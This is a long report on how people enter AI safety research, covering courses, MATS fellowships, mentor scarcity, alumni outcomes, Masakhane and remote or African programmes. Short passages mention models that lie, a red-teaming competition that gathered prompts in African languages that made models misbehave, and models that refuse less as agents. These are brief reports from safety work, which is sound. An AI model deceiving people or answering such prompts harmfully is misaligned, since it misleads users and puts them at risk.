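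The value of the course depends heavily on how many of the 21 people admitted would have finished alone, and that number is missing. If 20 per cent would have, TARA produced about 15 additional finishers, at a reported cost of about A$1,300 each. If 70 per cent would have, it produced about four, at A$4,400 each.

### A trial that would measure the difference

TARA or ARENA could find out by assigning places at random. The organisers would select everyone who met their standard and could attend on Saturdays, then give half of them the usual course. The other half would get the same exercises, computing credits and project deadline, but no group or teacher. Both halves should pay the same deposit, because otherwise the trial couldn't separate the effect of the deposit from that of the Saturday sessions.

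After 14 weeks, everyone would take the same test, including those who had stopped studying. It should go beyond repeating the exercises. The organisers could hand out a small transformer with a planted error, such as a missing causal mask, which lets the model see later tokens, and ask what was wrong with the results. Markers should not know how each person had studied. The organisers would then compare everyone offered the course, whether or not they had turned up, with everyone not offered it, because comparing only those who finished would reintroduce the selection effect.

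A smaller effect would take more people to detect. If the real completion rates were 90 and 42 per cent, about 20 people in each half would be enough to detect the difference reliably. If they were 80 and 60 per cent, it would take about 80 in each half, or two rounds of TARA at its early-2026 size. Detecting a rise from 30 to 45 per cent in the share who go on to a fellowship or a job in AI safety would take about 160 in each half.

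Organisers already turn away good applicants, though they may object to doing so by lottery. ARENA 8.0 alone had more than 500 unsuccessful applicants. A future round could restrict the lottery to borderline cases. TARA runs twice a year, so it could promise the people studying alone a place in the next round. That would be kinder, but some would then stop studying and wait for the taught course, making self-study look less effective than it is. The promise would also limit the comparison of careers to about six months.

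A third group, studying in online pairs without a teacher, would make the trial more useful for widening the field. ARENA in 12 Weeks proposes much the same arrangement for its small groups. If the pairs did nearly as well as the Saturday group, organisers could offer partners to people in places that will never have enough learners for a local course. If they did no better than people working alone, the Saturday group's advantage would probably come from the teacher or the day spent in a room together, both of which are much harder to provide to someone in a small town.

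## MATS and the scarcity of mentors

MATS advises people who want one of its research fellowships to take a course such as ARENA, work on their own projects and post the results. Much of that preparation is now free. The fellowship is harder to expand because each fellow needs regular time from an experienced researcher.

### From application to extension

Applicants choose one or more of seven tracks, which range from experiments on models to policy and biosecurity. MATS asks them for two long written answers, contact details for two referees and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who pass this stage on the experimental track then take one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Next they apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors often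 interview applicants or set them a work test before ranking them. Applicants also rank the streams, and MATS combines the two rankings so that each successful applicant gets a single offer.

The main programme lasts twelve weeks, at 40 hours a week, mostly in Berkeley and otherwise in London. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows get $1,600 a week, travel, housing, a desk in a shared office, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with planning and whatever is holding up the project.

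Fellows whose mentors endorse them can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. About 80 per cent of those who apply succeed. MATS (2026) estimates that extensions make up around 60 per cent of fellows' time in the programme, so the usual description of it as a three-month fellowship understates its length.

MATS is expensive to run. For summer 2027, it is offering each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing, a total of $43,200 before housing, food, travel and staff.

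### What a mentor adds to the reading

A mentor helps a researcher choose a problem. In the largest stream described in MATS's *Summer 2026*, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects they want done. Fellows get about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. Someone studying at home can read a published list of open problems, but won't know which ones another team has nearly finished or which have turned out to be dead ends.

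A mentor can also catch mistakes early. Suppose a fellow trains a probe to detect a model's lies, and it is right 95 per cent of the time. An experienced researcher might ask whether the lies in the test set were longer than the true statements. If they were, the probe may only be detecting length. If the fellow finds this out at a weekly meeting, they lose a few days of work. A person working alone could build on the result for two months before a reader of the write-up points out the flaw, or might never learn of it.

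The last thing is a reference that employers believe, which a reading list can't provide. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They put little weight on ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They gave great weight to the opinion of a safety researcher they knew, who had worked with the candidate and could compare them with others.

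Former fellows value their peers as well as their mentors. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 72 per cent called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82 per cent said the same of the other fellows. The less useful mentors were mostly those with very little time or little mentoring experience. The rating for peers is encouraging for cheaper programmes, since peers are much easier to find than mentors. But these peers had passed the same demanding selection and worked in the same office, so a study group that anyone can join might be less valuable.

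### Free preparation and a fixed number of places

MATS admitted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. The 2025 figure counts everyone who sent in a first application, and the rate was about 7 per cent among those who completed every stage.

| Round | Fellows | Mentors | Applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 33% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | about 20 | 15% |
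| Summer 2025 | – | – | 4.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | – |

Between summer 2022 and summer 2026, the number of places at MATS roughly quadrupled while the number of applicants rose more than tenfold. If all 31 fellows in MATS's *Summer 2022* came through the open application, about 95 people applied that year. At least 1,373 applied for summer 2026.

Many other fellowships admit fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, usually takes about 3 per cent and estimates that similar programmes take between 1 and 5 per cent. The chance of getting in somewhere is higher than these rates suggest, because people apply to several programmes. Six applications with an independent 3 per cent chance each would give a 17 per cent chance of at least one offer. In practice the chances are not independent, and the same strong applicants get several offers.

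Free courses can make this queue longer without adding anyone to the field. If a fellowship has 50 places and 100 qualified applicants, and a good open curriculum brings 100 more people to the same standard, the fellowship still admits 50. It may get slightly better fellows, but a qualified applicant's chance of a place drops from one in two to one in four.

The curriculum could still widen the field, depending on how the fellowship chooses among the 200 applicants. If it chose by lottery, about 25 of the 50 places would go to the newcomers. If it accepted only people with a reference from a known researcher, and 80 of the original applicants but only 10 of the newcomers had one, the newcomers would get about 6 places, even though the free material had prepared them equally well.

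#### Are mentors really the limit?

MATS has called mentor time its limiting constraint, but its records only partly support this. For the winter 2024–25 round, 87 people applied to be mentors and together wanted 223 fellows, while MATS expected to admit 80. A year earlier, it was short of money and could not admit as many people as its chosen mentors wanted. Its number of mentors has also grown much faster than its number of fellows, though many mentors now share fellows.

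MATS seems to be short of mentors it trusts and of money to pay for their fellows. A panel of advisers rates would-be mentors out of ten. In winter 2024–25, MATS generally took those who scored at least seven, plus some with lower scores to keep a range of research topics. For winter 2026, it accepted 27 per cent of those who offered to mentor. In a discussion of Thomas-Walters (2026), *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two directors, wrote that strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows.

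When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 mentors what they would give up by taking one more fellow, 95 per cent said it would slow progress on their own projects. Those projects are also alignment research, so extra mentoring takes time from other work in the field, even when the mentor is unpaid.

### What became of the fellows

In January 2026, MATS reported that about 80 per cent of its alumni were working in AI safety or security. By August, it was reporting 75 per cent for alumni who had finished before 2026. It did not explain its counting method alongside either figure.

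The 2024 survey, which covered the first four rounds, is better documented. In it, 78 per cent of respondents said they were working on alignment, but only 49 per cent had a job or internship in the field. The other 29 per cent were doing research independently, which could mean they had a good grant or were living on savings between applications.

72 people replied, or 46 per cent of those eligible. Between 36 and 90 per cent of all eligible alumni were working on alignment, depending on how many of the non-respondents were. The true share was probably below the 78 per cent found among respondents, since successful alumni are more likely to reply.

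Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, avoided the problem of unanswered surveys by looking up alumni on LinkedIn. He found 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and also estimated that about 80 per cent were still in AI safety. This is less independent support than it appears, because Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and calls the figure rough. He could also only find people who mention their fellowship on their profile, and someone who has left the field may well omit it.

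The field's size is another reason not to apply the 80 per cent figure to everyone now in training. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, about as many as work in the whole field. If 80 per cent of them stayed, the field would have to absorb at least 1,600 newcomers in a year, whereas a field of 2,000 that grows by a fifth adds 400. Some fellows will go back to a degree and some will replace people who leave, but the field would still have to hire far faster to absorb the rest.

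#### Second fellowships

In Clay's data, 21.5 per cent of alumni had done at least one other fellowship (12.4 per cent before and 11.1 per cent after, including a few who did both). MATS tends to be the last fellowship people do. Only 6.9 per cent of its alumni did another afterwards, compared with 20.2 per cent at ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge.

About one place in eight went to a person who had already had a fellowship. Clay thinks this is inefficient, because none of the nine fellowships is meant to be much more advanced than the rest. One reader replied that some people may need six months to change careers instead of three. Both could be right, but when programmes turn away more than nine applicants in ten, a second fellowship for one person takes a place from somebody else.

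The same figures suggest that most fellows had not previously done other fellowships. That would be good news for outsiders, but it is uncertain because people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

#### Would they have got there anyway?

In the 2024 survey, 30 per cent of respondents said they would have done MATS for no stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research without help, so MATS's results may be largely a selection effect.

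At the start of its winter 2023–24 round, before fellows could know how things would turn out, MATS asked them what they would probably be doing if they weren't in the programme. Twenty-four per cent said independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13 per cent said alignment research with a mentor. Others expected to be working at an ordinary technology company or taking classes. So perhaps a third would have been doing alignment research that winter anyway, and many of the rest might have started a year later.

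Thomas-Walters checked 17 talent programmes and found that none had published any comparison group. She proposes that programmes use their existing application scores to compare applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff. ARENA has done this but has not published the results. Single cohorts are too small for this comparison, so programmes would need to pool their data.

An organiser at another programme, ML4Good, objected that its best three participants often matter more than the other twelve combined, and that comparing borderline applicants does not show how a programme affects them. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. That is a reasonable answer for getting a job, but a weaker one for founding an organisation, which may depend on meeting a collaborator at the right moment. The founder of Apollo Research,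 which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has said the organisation would not exist without MATS.

Founders also matter because they create jobs. MATS reports that about 10 per cent of its alumni have co-founded an organisation or research team. A fellow who takes an existing job may only displace another good candidate, but one who starts a group of ten makes room for nine more people.

### Who doesn't get through

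MATS wrote in its report on winter 2023–24 that it would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant". That policy is defensible because mentors' time is scarce, but it means that most of the program's selection mistakes are rejections of capable people with unusual records.

Judgments of junior researchers' promise are bound to contain many errors. Thomas-Walters describes a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior safety researchers and later rated them again. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically shifted by more than a point out of ten. Of the two researchers who did best, one had first been rated "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

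The need for research experience is probably the largest barrier. MATS says its ideal applicant has done technical research, generally at postgraduate level, and understands the field about as well as someone who has taken a BlueDot course. Free material can provide that understanding but not the research experience. MATS encourages people who don't meet its criteria to apply anyway, and some get in. Still, only 3 per cent of the winter 2023–24 fellows had no college education, while 28 per cent had a doctorate or were working on one.

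References are a similar problem for people who have studied alone. They may have a manager or former lecturer who will vouch for them, but probably no one who can compare them with other alignment researchers. They need a mentor to get that kind of reference, which would itself help them get a mentor.

Applying takes unpaid time. One applicant who kept a log spent 22 hours applying to MATS, 13 of them on applications to particular streams, and didn't get a place. Pivotal has shortened its form because it became more concerned about how much time applicants spend, and most people should now finish the main part in under an hour. Even so, with about 33 applicants for each place, an hour each adds up to most of a working week per fellow, before any interviews.

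Joining MATS can also require moving to Berkeley or London. MATS arranges J1 visas for people who need one to come to Berkeley, but it offers no visa support for London. It usually suggests London to people who can't get an American visa, which does little for an applicant in Lagos who doesn't already have the right to work in Britain. Mentors can choose to accept remote participants. Exceptional candidates can take part part-time, but not in Berkeley on a J1 visa, so a foreign parent who can spare only 20 hours a week would have to take part from home or from Britain.

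Money is less of a barrier here than in most of the programmes described so far. MATS did cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after the summer of 2023, because alumni said they would have accepted less, and the saving paid for about 18 more fellows. It acknowledged that asking alumni left out anyone who had not joined because the stipend was too low. It had heard of one person whom the lower rate put off. MATS now pays $1,600 for a 40-hour week, which is $40 an hour again.

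#### Gender and country

MATS's recent figures, given earlier, show more women among its applicants but no clear trend among those whom mentors select. The older figures, from winter 2023–24, are similar, with 4.6 men for every woman among applicants and four among fellows, a difference of about one person in a cohort of 63. Among mentors there were twelve men for every woman, or about two women in total.

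MATS has published almost nothing about which countries its fellows come from, except that roughly half are international. That share is higher than one might expect for a programme based mainly in California, and paying for flights and housing must help. But the figure can't show whether MATS reaches the countries that are almost absent from surveys of AI researchers, because fellows from Canada, Britain and Germany count as international just as those from Kenya and Indonesia do.

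### Why employers avoid beginners

A fellowship leads to a career only if someone then hires the fellow. The employers Teichman interviewed described the same shortage of mentors that MATS faces. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops, and an organisation that grows too fast can use up its supervisors' time. Many employers therefore hire only people who can set their own direction and be useful almost immediately, even when they have the money to hire more. Some larger organisations had room for juniors but couldn't get approval for the posts.

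The scarcity of mentors explains why fellowships have become so important for hiring. An employer who hires the wrong person loses months of a senior researcher's attention. A mentor who has watched someone work for three months can say whether they need constant help, which an employer can't learn from an interview. Some of those interviewed thought three months was still too short to tell.

Outsiders face another obstacle at the big AI companies. Putting a safety measure into a product means reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at everything else, and people can learn to do this only inside the company. The companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ, so outsiders have a better chance of getting a research post.

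#### What coding agents change

AI agents can now write whole features of a program, and the interviewees expected this to reduce demand for juniors who mainly carry out other people's plans. Experienced engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed and tell it what to fix, while juniors more often accept the code, and someone has to rewrite it later. The interviewees expected that within two to five years they would need fewer people for routine technical work and more who can choose good questions, check an agent's results and direct several agents at once.

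These were impressions from 23 conversations, and nobody has systematically checked the predictions in MATS's previous report, from 2024. But agents have improved so much since late 2025 that the forecast now looks cautious, if anything.

Free coding curricula are best at teaching people to build a known thing correctly, which is also what AI agents do best. Finishing the exercises will therefore impress employers less than it used to. They may still be worth doing, because a person who has never written an attention step will struggle to notice when an agent has written it wrongly.

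The change could help people from other professions. A psychologist with a good idea for an experiment used to need a programmer, and may now need only an AI agent and someone to check the result. But this will widen the field only if employers recognise good ideas from people with no record in machine learning, and their comments to Teichman suggest they rely heavily on people they know.

Senior researchers were once juniors whom somebody supervised, so if each organisation sensibly declines to train beginners, the field will stay short of supervisors in the longer term.

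### Adding mentors and research managers

The obvious remedy is to train more mentors. If one in ten of MATS's 631 alumni mentored two fellows a year, they would provide 126 places, slightly more than the whole summer 2026 round. At $43,200 each for stipends and computing, the places would cost about $5.4 million. The new mentors might be less effective, since MATS alumni found inexperienced mentors among the least useful, and in the Polish trial described earlier the benefit came almost entirely from mentors with management experience. But people learn to mentor by doing it, and the winter 2023–24 mentors thought they had become noticeably better.

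Research managers are another option, since a person can be good at keeping projects moving without being an outstanding researcher. However, the median mentor in winter 2023–24 reported gaining only four productive hours from research management over the programme. A fellow needs at least twelve hours of meetings, so supervising one more person would take the time saved by three mentors. The median fellow gained ten hours, which suggests that research managers do more to improve existing places than to create new ones.

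Among other changes, employers suggested that mentors fill in a standard assessment of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence, which employers who have never met the mentor could use. This would help people without connections, but only once they had won a fellowship.

Some also proposed four-week work trials, which they thought could assess four or five times as many candidates as a longer fellowship but would produce less research. The trials may be the more useful change for people who have taught themselves from free material. Taking four weeks off work is easier than taking twelve, and employers would see what these candidates can do before asking who can vouch for them.

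## Open research groups: Masakhane and remote alignment projects

Fellowships turn most applicants away because experienced researchers have little time to supervise. Some research groups let people contribute without first winning a place. Masakhane, a network that builds language technology for African languages, has worked this way since 2019, and several alignment programmes now let people do research part-time from home.

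Masakhane began at the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine-learning school in Africa, according to *Masakhane* (2020). *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (∀, Nekoto and colleagues, 2020), which describes how the network operates, reports that only five of the 2,695 author affiliations at the five main conferences on natural language processing (the use of computers to analyse and produce human language) in 2018 were African. The ∀, the mathematical symbol for "for all", is listed as first author to represent everyone in the network.

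### How a newcomer joined

Masakhane set no entry requirements, because few people in sub-Saharan Africa get to go to university. Members talked on Slack and held weekly video meetings and reading groups. They voted on the agendas, and they posted the notes so that anyone who missed a few weeks could catch up.

A newcomer who wanted to build a translation system could start from a tutorial notebook that combined instructions with code and ran on Google's computers. They chose a language, trained a small transformer on pairs of matching sentences, and submitted the model with its settings and score. Anyone could then rerun it and try to beat the score.

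People who didn't program helped gather and translate text. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped a programmer get parliamentary records that were public but hidden behind internal tools. A Namibian participant met Damara speakers to collect and translate phrases about their clothing, songs and prayers. A group of Nigerians translated their own writing, including undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. Roles weren't fixed, so someone who came because they wanted school materials in their own language could learn to train a model with help from a more experienced member.

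Masakhane's 2020 paper lists almost 50 authors, whose affiliations include the South African parliament and a Nigerian college of dental technology. Joint authorship like this gives newcomers public proof of their work, which people who study alone usually lack.

### What the network produced

Within about a year, Masakhane had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. They had published 46 benchmarks (trained translation systems with scores for others to improve on), most for translating English into one of 39 African languages. More than ten participants had gone on to publish at conference workshops.

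Only 33 people, about 8 per cent of participants, contributed the benchmarks. That is close to the completion rate of a free online course, though many of the others may have translated, collected texts or joined discussions. Most of the 37 members surveyed were undergraduates, and not all of them studied computer science. So Masakhane brought in people without research training, but not necessarily many without access to university.

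Masakhane has since grown to more than 3,000 members on Slack, according to *The African Languages Lab* (2025), and *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) counts 359 models and 25 datasets. Joining a Slack group takes about as much effort as registering for a MOOC, so the datasets are better evidence of activity than the membership. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) reports that Masakhane has helped organise a yearly workshop on African languages at major conferences since 2020. The workshop gives newcomers somewhere to publish.

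These efforts have broadened participation in one part of the field much more than in the field as a whole. Fewer than 1 per cent of language technology researchers work in Africa.

### Why experts needed the newcomers

One Masakhane experiment shows that speakers could correct translations that experts who didn't know the language could not. The project's Dendi system scored 22 on religious texts like those it had learned from, using BLEU, a common 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. A Dendi speaker then corrected the system's translation of a COVID-19 survey. The BLEU score between the two versions was 0.3, which means the speaker kept almost none of the machine's wording.

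The Yoruba and Igbo systems had similar amounts of training data and similar scores on religious texts (39 and 35), so a researcher who spoke neither language would have judged them about equal in quality. But on the survey, Yoruba scored 86 and Igbo 12. ∀ and colleagues think dialect explains the Igbo result, because the training data mixed several dialects and the person correcting it had to pick one.

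Eleven volunteers corrected 707 translations in nine languages within ten days. The checks were imperfect, since only Hausa had two evaluators and they agreed only moderately. But a fluent speaker with no training in machine learning could tell whether a sentence was wrong, so Masakhane did not need a senior researcher to review every contribution.

The work was also easy to divide. A person working on Luo didn't have to wait for the person working on Shona, and both could use the same notebook. Each new language added work that nobody else was doing, so newcomers didn't have to compete for places as they would in a fellowship.

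Masakhane still needed experts. Its notebooks used a translation toolkit for beginners. Julia Kreutzer, the toolkit's lead developer, was at Google and co-wrote the paper. Experienced researchers from other countries mentored African members and learned about the languages in return. The mentors had a reason to give their time, because they could not have done the research without the people they were teaching.

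#### Money and unpaid work

The evaluators were volunteers, some of whom asked family and friends for help. Igbo evaluators had trouble typing the language's accented letters without a suitable keyboard. Google's free notebooks were enough for small models, but Masakhane needed a Google Cloud grant to train on larger datasets. Unpaid work favours people with spare time and reliable internet, and Masakhane has published nothing on its members' incomes that would show how many people this excluded.

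The Gates Foundation, Google.org and Microsoft have since begun providing money and cloud computing for African language technology in a project with Masakhane, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). The paper treats the network as proof that communities can overcome a lack of resources. That is fair for Masakhane's first year, but the newer plans, such as recording 500 hours of speech in each of 50 languages, are hard to imagine without paid staff.

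### Alignment research from home

SPAR and AI Safety Camp put people into small teams that work online for three months. Apart Research runs weekend hackathons in which teams produce a short research report, and it offers the best teams further support.

| | SPAR | AI Safety Camp | Apart's Global South hackathon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round | Over 130 projects (spring 2026) | 27 projects (January–April 2026) | 216 reports (June 2026) |
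| Time needed | 5–40 hours a week | 10 hours a week | 48 hours |
| Supervision | A mentor, 2–10 hours a week | A research lead and weekly meetings | Mentors at some local hubs |
| Countries | 55 (autumn 2025) | No public count | Hubs in 11 countries |
| Dropout | No public figure | No public figure | About 40–45% of those expected did not come, at the hubs with figures |
| Output and careers, all rounds | Over 50 publications | 43 jobs, 10 organisations founded | 22 papers; 26 placements by 2025 |

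#### SPAR

SPAR doesn't require research experience, though some projects need particular skills. Its mentors typically have about as much experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow. People at that level are much easier to find than senior researchers, which helps explain how SPAR can offer so many projects.

In autumn 2025, SPAR had 309 participants working on 80 projects, according to Kairos, which runs it. That is about four to a project, so a mentor who gives the minimum of two hours a week has about half an hour for each person. Participants came from 55 countries, but that count would be the same if 255 of them lived in the United States and one lived in each of 54 other countries. A table of participants by country would show how evenly they were spread.

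SPAR reports that most projects lead to a paper or preprint with participants as co-authors. But Kairos's totals are 50 or more publications from over 800 people, which, at four people per project, is about one publication for every four projects. These totals may leave out preprints or recent work. SPAR also says that some participants found jobs in AI safety, but not how many.

#### AI Safety Camp

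AI Safety Camp's organisers choose projects, and people form teams around them. According to AI Safety Camp, one interpretability project in the tenth round listed 23 members and reported intermediate results, while another team submitted a paper to a major AI conference. Alignment projects can evidently take on many people, but it's unclear from the member list how much each person did.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. That would be 7 to 13 of the 130 participants in the 2024 round. A preliminary result put the cost at $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, less than MATS spends on one fellow's stipend and computing. The estimate relies on surveys and on judgements about who would have joined the field anyway, so it could easily be too generous.

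A former participant who works at Apollo Research wrote in a comment on *Funding case AI Safety Camp* that the camp got them into the field and that five colleagues had also taken part. Apollo's founder credits MATS with the organisation's existence. Both programmes may have been necessary, but adding up their reported successes will count some people twice.

Who can take part in AI Safety Camp depends on money. The camp offers stipends only when it has the funds, at $1,000 per team member and $1,500 per research lead. It pays the leads first, then team members in low-income countries. For the tenth round, it expected to need at most $28,000 for these team members, enough for 28 people. In 2024 the camp nearly shut down because its organisers were running out of savings.

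#### Apart's hackathons

Apart held its Global South AI Safety Hackathon in June 2026, with 17 local hubs in Latin America, Africa and Asia. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) describes one of them. Gelves, a political scientist who had never been to a hackathon, received 179 applications for about 40 places. He asked applicants what problem they wanted to work on and how they would begin, and gave priority to people who already knew something about AI safety. He accepted about 60, 33 came, and 25 of those submitted a report. Most had never done AI safety research.

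The hub cost about $104 per person, not counting Gelves's unpaid time. Participants paid for their own mobile data and computing. Of the 16 who answered a survey afterwards, 14 said they were trying to move into AI safety, though people are likely to say this just after a weekend they enjoyed.

In Mexico, 106 people registered for two hubs and an online group, and 65 took part, at about $35 each. None had done AI safety research before. AI Safety México calls it notable that one of the 19 Mexican projects ranked in the top fifth of all entries and four in the top half. If the projects had been average, about four would have reached the top fifth and nine or ten the top half. Bogotá did much better, with 6 of its 11 projects in the top fifth. It admitted people more selectively and had expert mentors available all weekend, but with so few projects, luck could also explain much of the difference.

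Gelves concludes that the limit was organisers' time, not talent or money. But a salary would have bought that time, so money was a limit too. Teams working on technical projects also wanted more help in person. Most of Colombia's few technical experts live abroad, so a cheap weekend only delays the shortage of mentors.

Apart's own figures are consistent with this. By 2025 its events had attracted more than 3,500 people, while 105 had joined its fellowship, which lasts three to six months and provides mentors, computing and project management. That is 3 per cent, about the same as the admission rate of a competitive fellowship. Apart also reported 26 placements at other organisations and warned that it would run out of money that June. It survived and now reports more than 6,000 participants. Its newer page still gives the number of peer-reviewed papers as 22, but that figure may not have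 been updated.

### Programmes based in Africa

ILINA, a regional programme in Kenya, combines open teaching with paid research. In 2024 it ran a 12-week seminar, in Nairobi and online, for students and recent graduates from across Africa. Its fellows attended the seminar, then spent at least 20 hours a week for about three months on a mentored project. ILINA paid each fellow $3,500 (ILINA Program, 2024). Counting only project hours, that is about $15 an hour, compared with $40 at MATS. ILINA has since sought funding for $12,000 stipends to bring its pay closer to that of similar fellowships.

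ILINA's results are hard to judge because it gives no numbers. It reports that alumni have joined other fellowships, including one at GovAI, which studies AI governance, and ILINA Program's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* adds that some alumni work at leading governance organisations. One of ILINA's priorities for 2026 is advising African governments on AI policy, a subject on which a researcher from Nairobi may well know more than one from London.

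A programme in Africa may still recruit mostly from outside Africa. The first Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, held in Cape Town in early 2026, accepted about one in 100 applicants. Its ten fellows came from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are African, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The location still helps people who can't get American or British visas. The programme also costs less than the big fellowships, at about $20,500 per fellow.

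A short camp in South Africa in November 2024 probably did more for local recruitment. Six of its roughly 25 participants started the first AI safety groups at two South African universities, and two reached the later stages of applications to competitive programmes, according to a report on Manifund, a funding website.

### Where alignment resembles Masakhane

Most alignment research lacks the features that made Masakhane work. A newcomer in Kampala knows nothing special about a language model's internals that would give them an advantage over a researcher in London. An experiment can be divided into parts, but someone has to choose the parts, and judging the result usually takes an expert. Established researchers can therefore do the work without newcomers and often find that quicker.

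Multilingual safety testing is an exception. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but mostly in English. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that safety judgements on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8 per cent of the time.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages and found that they often failed to help with dangerous requests only because their answers were too garbled to be useful, not because they had refused. People who speak these languages can tell the difference. Someone who can't read Wolof might count a garbled answer as safe behaviour, but as the model's Wolof improves, it could start giving harmful answers that people can understand.

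Thirteen of AfriGuard's 23 authors list Masakhane as an affiliation, and two of them, Salomey Osei and Blessing Sibanda, also co-wrote the 2020 paper. Osei was then at an African master's programme in machine intelligence. This is a rare case in which one can follow people from an open research group into safety research, though it doesn't prove that Masakhane led them there.

Groups can divide this work by language, as Masakhane did with translation, and fluent speakers can check it. An AI model wrote AfriGuard's scenarios and prompts in English, and three native speakers from the relevant country judged whether each prompt was safe. Google's software did the translation, and speakers corrected it. Azime and colleagues paid the people who labelled the prompts, whereas Masakhane could not pay its evaluators in its early days.

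Finding enough speakers is still difficult. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from questions by 155 professionals in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders. But only four volunteers checked the translations, with 20 examples each. For the other six languages in the final dataset, the researchers relied on an automatic score. They dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka, because its translations scored close to zero.

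#### Contributors or suppliers of data?

A competition in spring 2026 was more open. The mobile industry association GSMA and Zindi, a platform for data scientists, invited people to find prompts in African languages that made models misbehave. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) reports that 1,220 people joined and 320 took part. They competed for $5,000 in prizes and submitted 42,329 prompts, of which 4,216 passed the checks.

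AI models judged the entries, and organisers then tested whether each attack worked repeatedly. Using AI judges allowed the competition to handle far more entries than human experts could have read, but the judges may misunderstand the same languages as the models they are judging. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint exercise by several governments' AI safety institutes, compares AI judges with human ones and recommends testing AI judges with different models, instructions and languages before relying on them.

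Participants in the competition had much less say than Masakhane's members. The organisers chose the problem, the target models and the scoring, and participants supplied prompts. Someone who does that for a month can learn a lot about how models fail, but very little about choosing a research question. The benchmark may also go unused. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026) points out that the benchmark contains no results for any model, and that its value depends on companies running the tests.

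Another risk is that people from outside the usual countries will enter the field only as experts on their own country. The five projects by Colombian teams that won prizes or honourable mentions suggest broader interests. Three dealt with Colombian subjects, such as drone attacks by armed groups. The other two were about which steps in a model's reasoning lead to social bias and why models are less likely to refuse harmful requests when they work as agents.
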